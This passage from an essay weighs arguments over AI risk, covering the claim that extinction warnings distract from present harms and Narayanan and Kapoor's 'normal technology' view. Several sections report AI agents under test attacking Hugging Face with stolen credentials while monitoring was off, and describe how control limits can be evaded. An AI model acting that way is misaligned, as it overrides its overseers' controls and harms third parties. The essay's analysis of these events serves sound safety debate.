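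That is a little unfair to the letter, which asked about propaganda and jobs, and the critics supported its proposal to watermark synthetic media. They differ from the letter more in whom they discuss. They want a say for immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a chatbot's worst output. They also insist that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

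Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender made a fuller case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cite wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. In 2025 they published a book on the subject, *The AI Con*.

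*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the AI industry, is mainly about corporate power. The institute notes that the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was already a central political question, and argues that nobody can hold the AI industry accountable without confronting that power. So the critics draw their own connection between social media and AI, based on the companies that own both. Their argument doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, or even working very well.

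Some of these critics take safety seriously. According to the AI Now Institute in November 2026, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She recommends established methods of risk assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) concedes more to the other side. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence when existing models already need governing.

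### Audits, cases and testimony

The critics mostly rely on audits, documented cases and workers' accounts. To audit software that screens job applications, for example, a researcher could submit 1,000 applications under names common among white Americans, then the same 1,000 under names common among Black Americans. If the software passes 300 of the first set and 240 of the second, the names alone have reduced the second group's chances by a fifth. Anyone with access to the software can repeat the test.

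A documented case, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match, shows that a harm happens and who was responsible, but not how often it happens. The chatbot lawsuits don't show how often harm happens either. Workers can describe things their employers would never publish, including what it is like to label violent text all day. Their protests are a different kind of evidence. In April 2026 Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender's newsletter, covered a 24-hour walkout at the news organisation ProPublica, whose managers had refused to rule out AI-related layoffs. The walkout is evidence that journalists fear these layoffs, but it can't show whether they will happen.

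Hanna and Bender distrust research by AI companies, much of which they call "junk science" because outsiders can't reproduce it. One of their examples is a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another is OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems absent from their training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI wouldn't describe the data. Their complaint is fair, but it also applies to company figures that support the critics' case, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis.

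Evidence of present harms arrives only after a product has reached people, so it reveals little about a system nobody has built. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and three co-authors, defends relying only on such evidence, arguing that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant ones. But the other side fears an irreversible harm that can happen only once, and waiting for documented cases of such a harm is a poor policy. The attack on Hugging Face has also narrowed the gap between the two sides' evidence, because it is a documented case, partly investigated by outsiders, of AI agents doing what their makers had forbidden.

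### What might be diverted

The distraction argument needs four premises.

1. Attention, money and legislative time for AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some of them.
3. Much of what it uses would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms had the better claim to it.

If all four are true, talk of extinction leaves the people AI is harming worse protected than they should be.

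Richards and his co-authors support the first premise by pointing out that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to. The second is hard to deny. The third is the main factual point in dispute, and it could easily be false. A reader who clicks on an article about killer robots might otherwise have read about football, or might go on to read about facial recognition. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness.

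The fourth premise depends on how likely extinction is, so studies of attention cannot settle it. Moving some money from work on bias to work on control would be reasonable if the chance of extinction were 10%, but wasteful if it were negligible.

The answer also depends on what is supposedly being diverted, since public concern, media attention, money and legislation can each shift without the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about deepfakes while a ministry assigns all five of its AI specialists to bioweapons.

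Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument with more emphasis on who benefits. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little support for any of this. For instance, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the increase better than talk of extinction does. Uuk has a side in the dispute, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

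They are less convincing about executives. They say executives have always dominated policy discussions, as in tobacco and energy, and have usually played down the risks of their products. That makes it stranger that the heads of AI companies signed a statement about extinction, which the critics can at least explain.

### The headline experiments

For years the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rested mainly on opinion. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who study AI and its future. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the subject drew attention away from other voices and from what AI could usefully do. The interviews show that the complaint predates ChatGPT, but they can't show that it is correct.

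Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

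Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

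Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, but the question also used the word "likely", so they may have answered about probability. The second study therefore had separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study had questions about capability, likelihood and impact.

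The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale, with the adjusted p-value in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers adjust p-values upwards when they test many hypotheses, because some will be low by chance. A dash means the paper gives no such result.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
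|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.005) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.005) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

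If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the last four rows should be negative. Nearly all the figures are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. In the third study, people in every group also rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. The fall is only about a twentieth of the 1-to-10 scale's range, and its adjusted p-value misses the usual threshold of 0.05 by 0.001, though such a narrow miss doesn't show that there was no fall. The best reason to doubt the result is that the larger third study didn't replicate it. Based on the unadjusted p-value in the third study (0.45), the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42.

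However, the third study had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate every statement in a category instead of just one, as the second study had. The fall in the second study could have been a fluke or could have come mostly from the British half of the participants. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction is more accurate than their title.

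These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

But the control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace any other news. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never hear of the arrest can't worry about it. A test for that effect would compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms, preferably after each had read its own kind of news for months.

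People's reactions to one set of headlines also can't show how an institution behaves. A foundation officer might rate discrimination at 9 out of 10 before and after reading about extinction, and still move $300,000 from auditing welfare software to studying rogue AI because her board asked for it. Legislators may remain just as concerned about deepfakes but run out of committee time to address them. The distraction hypothesis is most plausible in institutions like these, where budgets or hours are fixed.

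### Attention and money

Most of the evidence about attention and money comes from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked at what happened to work on present harms after the extinction warnings that spring. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the existential-risk side.

Google searches for most of the critics and organisations Grunewald checked held steady or rose after the warnings. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around then. After allowing for general interest in AI, Grunewald estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and 0.4 in searches for Bender. But it also went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and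 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics".

As he says, this is weak evidence. The estimates are causal only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and in 2023 almost everything about AI was in the news. Public interest in the critics also isn't quite what they wanted. Journalists looking for someone to disagree with Hinton may have called Bender, which would raise interest in her without getting anyone to read about wage theft.

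The Ford Foundation increased its annual funding for two groups that work on present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

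So the critics' funding didn't collapse. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August grants before the warnings. The critics' share of funding may also have fallen, even if the amount didn't. Suppose donors spend $10 million a year on AI's harms, including $8 million on present ones. A few years later they spend $40 million, including $16 million on present harms. The critics' funding has doubled, but their share has fallen from 80% to 40%. Whether anyone diverted money from them depends on how the donors would otherwise have spent the remaining $24 million.

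Media attention is the most obvious place to look for distraction, but the evidence is surprisingly thin. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That research shows what the alarming stories were about, but not which stories editors dropped to make room for them. Someone could count articles about AI and discrimination before and after the spring of 2023, preferably with coverage of other technologies as a comparison, but none of these studies does.

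Some of the neglect is also older than the warnings. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reviewed a set of ethics guidelines for AI and found that hardly any discussed low wages, working conditions or the environmental cost of AI systems. None of them discussed existential threats, so talk of extinction was not the reason they overlooked workers.

### The visibility gap

In June 2024, almost a year before Hoes and Gilardi published, a team based mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London applied the argument to institutions. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers document and the risks governments discuss. They blame the gap on a narrow, technical idea of safety and on speculation about catastrophe, and cite the UK's AI Safety Summit and the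 G7's Hiroshima process as examples.

They reviewed 167 papers, most published between 2018 and mid-2023, and sorted the harms into 14 categories. They mapped these by whether they affect individuals, societies or the living world. For example, a biased screening tool can cost one applicant a job, while the energy and water use of the data centres behind a model affects everybody. The literature on bias and discrimination was especially large.

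Even if Hoes and Gilardi's results are right, they do little to weaken this argument, because a summit agenda can give present harms less attention without any change in public opinion. The 2023 summit supports the argument, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they weren't trying to minimise present harms, which they thought belonged in existing international processes and national policy. Grunewald finds this reasonable, since a conference on the global environment would also choose climate change over litter. But discrimination by an American company's model is less local than litter and can affect people in other countries.

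But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues classified only research papers, not government agendas, so the claim that governments overlook present harms depends on a few prominent examples. Other examples count against it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

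The catastrophic-risk bill may still have distracted from present harms despite his veto, because legislators, officials and lobbyists spent time on it that they could have spent on something else. A fair test would compare similar legislatures, some that heard a lot about extinction and some that heard little, to see which passed more protections for tenants, patients and workers. Nobody seems to have done this.

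It is also far from certain that present harms would get more attention if extinction got less. According to an article from VUB, a university in Brussels, discussion shifted from fundamental risks at the British summit to state control at its successor in Paris. Governments had started to treat AI as a strategic asset. One summit is weak evidence, but it suggests that discrimination may be competing for attention mainly with national rivalry and economic growth, which have much stronger lobbies than existential risk does.

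Some trade-offs are still real. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a government worried about bias might focus on rules for cleaning training data, which could do little about loss of control. Safety rules can also conflict directly with the critics' aims. A licensing system that only the largest companies can afford might make dangerous models easier to supervise, but it would entrench the firms that the AI Now Institute wants to weaken.

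A more conciliatory view is that existential risk needs little work of its own. If AI becomes dangerous only through careless, greedy or malicious people, better rules for those people would deal with both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They reply that somebody still has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most in them. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software was ordinary carelessness, but it took people who study how AI agents behave to explain what the agents were doing.

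### Where the reformers fit

Harris and Raskin are hard to place on either side of this dispute because they talk about both extinction and teenagers who die after confiding in chatbots, often in the same interview. People who warn of existential risk sometimes raise both concerns too. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, lists large-scale social harms alongside loss of control.

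This shows that one person can hold both concerns, which few critics would deny, but working on one could still take time away from the other. Somebody who thinks Instagram is still hurting girls could call the Center for Humane Technology's move to AI a diversion. The chatbot cases suggest, though, that the Center is applying its old concern to a new product.

The reformers and the critics also have different present harms in mind. Harris and Haidt mostly worry about technology's effects on everyone's attention, moods and children, while DAIR and AI Now worry about what powerful organisations do to people with little power, such as migrants and gig workers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues found that few of the papers they reviewed concentrated on people becoming overdependent on AI systems, the harm that now matters most to Harris. So the reformers can fairly say that their subject got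 little attention too, and talk of extinction wasn't the only reason.

The reformers' complaint need not be about extinction. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote to AI researchers, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that a focus on artificial general intelligence was hiding more immediate dangers, such as chatbot addiction. When an audience member objected that people already knew about those dangers, she answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

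### Do the warnings inflate what AI can do?

The critics also think the warnings advertise the product, because an investor who hears that a program might end the world will infer that it is very good. This objection would apply even if talk of extinction took no attention from anything else. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* reports that Bender and Hanna call doom an especially clever type of hype, because it credits AI with extraordinary powers and casts the people building it as heroes who will save humanity.

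Critics apply this argument to optimists as well. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes companies that constantly promise artificial general intelligence within months or weeks, which helps them raise money and makes their dominance look inevitable. In May 2026 Bender described the companies' warnings to the BBC as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling" and asks the companies to explain what their tools do and cost, as sellers of other consumer products would.

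Technology leaders reply that they are just warning people about an inevitable future, according to the BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it. Neither reply is decisive, because a company can sincerely believe a warning that also helps its share price, and it may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

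Hoes and Gilardi's results give the critics some support. Five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, so the warnings do make AI seem more powerful. Whether they make it seem more powerful than it is depends on how capable AI actually is.

In 2023 Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random, and said the models could not reason. A company that had taken the comparison literally would have been badly prepared for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One can still deny that those agents understood anything, but playing down what a system can do also harms people.

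The critics have a stronger case when a warning attributes desires to AI. In a speech at Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses the speech and calls stories like this the best advertising money can't buy. Such stories also fit the July evidence poorly, since several of the July agents sacrificed their own runs. Harris avoided attributing goals to the models in 2023, but people who hear his later warnings can easily assume that the models want to survive.

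DAIR worries that such language will lead people to blame the software and forget the company. That hasn't happened so far in American courts, where families and states are suing OpenAI and its rivals. It could happen more easily in public debate, where a story about an "escaped" AI attracts more attention than one about a monitoring system that somebody left off.

Harris can make his case without most of the claims the critics object to. Users felt understood by ELIZA, a far simpler program than today's chatbots, and a lonely teenager could get attached to a mediocre chatbot. A campaigner who wants a company to stop profiting from that attachment has to show what the company did and whom it hurt, which is the kind of evidence Hanna and Bender ask for.

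## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Bender and Hanna think AI companies inflate what their models can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to keep getting more capable but don't expect people to lose control of it. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarified that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They still expect AI to worsen discrimination, inequality and surveillance, to destroy many jobs in some occupations, and to weaken the press and democracy. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions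 and exploitation along with economic growth. These harms resemble the early stages of Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are unlikely to become existential.

Their argument therefore gives no reason to oppose laws on deepfakes or misinformation, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out. People on several sides still dislike the label "normal technology". Audrey Watters (2026) objected to it in a talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, and a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* complained that the phrase brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect.

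### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Invention can be very fast, but AI changes the economy only through the later stages, each of which has its own speed limit.

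"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as an example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The AI program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could expand real-world driving only as fast as safety allowed. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

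Harris stresses that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence that use lags behind access than of how much people use AI today.

The diffusion argument works better for jobs than for attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but not their views on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their arguments about jobs and attacks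 had always been separate. The danger from attacks depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the first internet worms completely upset that balance for a short time.

### Capability, power and control

The argument for loss of control has two steps. First, a more capable AI gains power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify its environment. Then it uses that power against people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence doubt that the first step can be stopped, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the system, or training it to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on stopping AI from gaining the power.

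Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, but the payment system accepts only approved suppliers, up to £500 per payment and 20 payments a day. The agent can then misspend at most £10,000 a day, whether it is misaligned, is fooled by a fraudster or makes an arithmetic error, and the company can enforce this limit without knowing the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor list many controls of this kind, including audits, live monitoring, minimal access to other systems, and circuit breakers that halt everything when some measure passes a limit.

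"AI as Normal Technology" argues that alignment is useful but weak as a main defence, partly because a model often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is running a shop or a phishing scam.

They also think the usual comparison between AI and people is misleading, because people can use AI. They doubt that AI alone will do far better than people working with AI, except at a few tasks, such as chess, where speed decides the outcome. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

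Controls like the £500 payment limit work only while the agent can't change them. An agent that is good at hacking could gain power no one granted it by raising the limit or stealing a manager's password, and the agents in the July attack did use stolen credentials. Using AI to supervise AI can also fail, since the supervisor may have the same faults as the AI it supervises. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. The project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

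Another of the six is that society can class some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero but more research could find out. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category and recommend research.

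The comparison is only partly reassuring, because watching an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit, whereas some questions about very capable AI may have no answer until somebody builds it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on others. A reader could therefore accept their whole description as the most likely future and still put the chance of disaster at 5%.

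### Why they treat social media as the exception

Harris and Raskin hold that an uncoordinated AI race ends in tragedy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are common and that governments know how to stop them. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed this way while other people bore the harm from accidents, and regulation changed that. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has done best. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind.

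But they admit that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, the market did not reward companies for protecting users, and regulators were slow. They give two reasons. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, and if it was, the maker's reputation suffers at once, but nobody can easily trace a teenager's depression to a ranking formula. Societies have also had a century to decide what they expect from car makers, who were not held responsible for safety in the early decades.

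They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. They therefore concede much of Harris's case, because he mostly worries about products whose harm is hard to trace. Chatbots seem to fall between the two. OpenAI has a record of what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, which is far more evidence than anyone has for a social media feed, but the company and his parents still disagree about whether ChatGPT caused his death.

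### Checkpoints

In a 2023 Noema essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that AI physically depends on people. It runs on chips and electricity, and people mine the metals, build the factories and repair the power lines. An AI that killed them would soon stop running. To do without people, it would first have to replace much of industry, which would give them many chances to notice and intervene.

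Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and reject its conclusion. People could have a chance to intervene and still fail to recognise it, to agree on what to do or to act in time.

The argument depends on how independent the checkpoints are. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of catching the danger at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance of missing the danger at all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the people in charge aren't looking at all, because they are in a hurry or trust the system too much. They would then miss the danger at every checkpoint, so the total chance of failure rises to just over 10%, and adding another twenty checkpoints would hardly change it.

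The July attack looks more like the second case, since OpenAI missed several warning signs and had left its monitoring software off. But people did eventually stop the agents, which were nowhere near controlling a power station.

The physical argument also assumes that an AI system needs to survive. Several of the July agents gave up their own runs, and an AI that helped release a dangerous virus would not need a chip factory afterwards.

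### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun shares Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism for a different reason. He thinks that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence however big they get, and that the advocates are therefore wrong to extrapolate from them.

Part of his argument is that a language model's errors accumulate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and builds on what it has already written. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course and the model never recovers, a 100-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

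LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. The child learns from this that unsupported objects fall and that people behind doors still exist. LeCun wants to build systems that learn such a model of the world from video and other sensory data, predict the results of possible actions, and choose among them.

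The calculation about errors is correct, but its assumption that mistakes go uncorrected looks much weaker than it once did. An agent that writes software can run it, see it fail and try again. If it caught and repaired 95% of its mistakes, its error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.05%, and it would complete 500 steps without a lasting error 78% of the time. The argument about experience is harder to dismiss, because it would explain why a model can break into a server and still misjudge a situation that a sensible adult would understand.

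Even if LeCun is right, his objection mostly concerns timing. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, through a different design, which would again raise the question of whether people could control them. His objection also gives little reason to dismiss the risk from systems that fall short of human intelligence but are very good at one dangerous task.

### What both sides signed

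In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, held a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future of AI and, to their surprise, found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then got the two sides to write down what they agreed on. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

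Much of the agreement between the two sides depends on strong AGI, their term for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Both sides hold that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

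The other points of agreement were these:

- AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- It might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not run critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons on its own.
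- Developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models.
- Governments need their own experts to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.
- A secret burst of self-improving AI would be dangerous.

The two sides' forecasts diverge a few years from now. When they signed, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think AI can't learn to match people at these jobs in a laboratory and will have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research.

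They also differ over control, though all of them want controls that would work on a misaligned system. *AI 2027* holds that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and that solving alignment is therefore extremely important for strong AGI.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. That is close to the central question about jobs, but it doesn't fit the dispute over safety, because an AI that matched people at everything could remain obedient, and one that fell short at many things could still get out of control.

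### What the authors changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the agent incidents in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in which they admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast it could improve at hacking.

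The original essay's most damaging mistake was about testing. In 2025 it argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. It said that if a robot sent out for paperclips stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. But the July agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested. The essay also predicted that agents trained to pursue one objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, because they broke into another company's servers and gained nothing by it.

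Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim about continuity, that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually, still holds. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm. They also note that the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, though they say it is not yet clear whether companies will change.

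This is a fair description of July, but it is weaker as a general claim because the list would not include an incident that nobody detected. OpenAI also took more than a week to investigate this incident, which is a long time if the next agents are more careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor now place themselves between two camps. They agree with cybersecurity professionals, who mostly blame negligence for the attack, that known methods would have prevented it. They also agree with safety researchers that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, but they still think extra money would do more good if spent on control rather than alignment.

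Some critics think events have refuted more of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims than the two admit. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed. Whether they have depends on the exact test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, so beating amateurs would not refute them. In 2025 they also discounted an experiment in which AI persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test ethically, which makes it hard to refute but also less useful.

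Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the idea that people will stay in control. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he argues that shutting down a rogue agent requires tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and having the means to force that hardware off. The last step could be impossible if the agent runs in a foreign data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor objected from the start to treating AI as a separate species, but Joseph's three conditions don't depend on that metaphor and would make a good test of any plan for controlling AI.

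Other sceptics were less troubled by the incidents. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" from science fiction and compares it to an alien landing. Mounk says Kaplan has also argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, so someone can doubt the extinction risk without doubting what AI can do.

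### The history of technology panics

Another argument for calm is that people have panicked about new technologies before. Amy Orben, who worked with Przybylski to measure the 0.4% association, gave the most careful account of these panics in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She describes a repeating cycle with four stages.

1. A new technology becomes popular, especially with the young, and adults blame it for changes they dislike.
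2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for an answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

Radio fits the pattern well. In 1941 Mary Preston reported in the *Journal of Pediatrics* that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Researchers studied radio's effects on children, but television became the main worry before they had settled the question.

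Social media fits the first three stages. The American expert reports on it shared less than 1% of their sources, which looks very much like scientists starting again. The fourth stage fits less well. Harris and Haidt have turned to AI before the argument about Instagram was settled, but worry about social media hasn't faded. Australia has passed an age limit for social media, and juries have found against Meta.

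The worry about teenagers and chatbots has followed the pattern closely so far, but the worry about extinction fits it only in part. Butler, Turing and Wiener wrote about machines taking over long before there was a popular AI product to blame, and many of today's warnings come from people who build the technology. The second stage does apply, because governments have asked scientific panels how serious the risk is.

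Orben's model describes how people react to a technology. It can't show whether a particular worry is true, since a society could go through all four stages over a technology that really was harming its children.

### When a false alarm is evidence

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on earlier alarms. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they conclude that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They do take AI seriously as a tool for criminals and governments.

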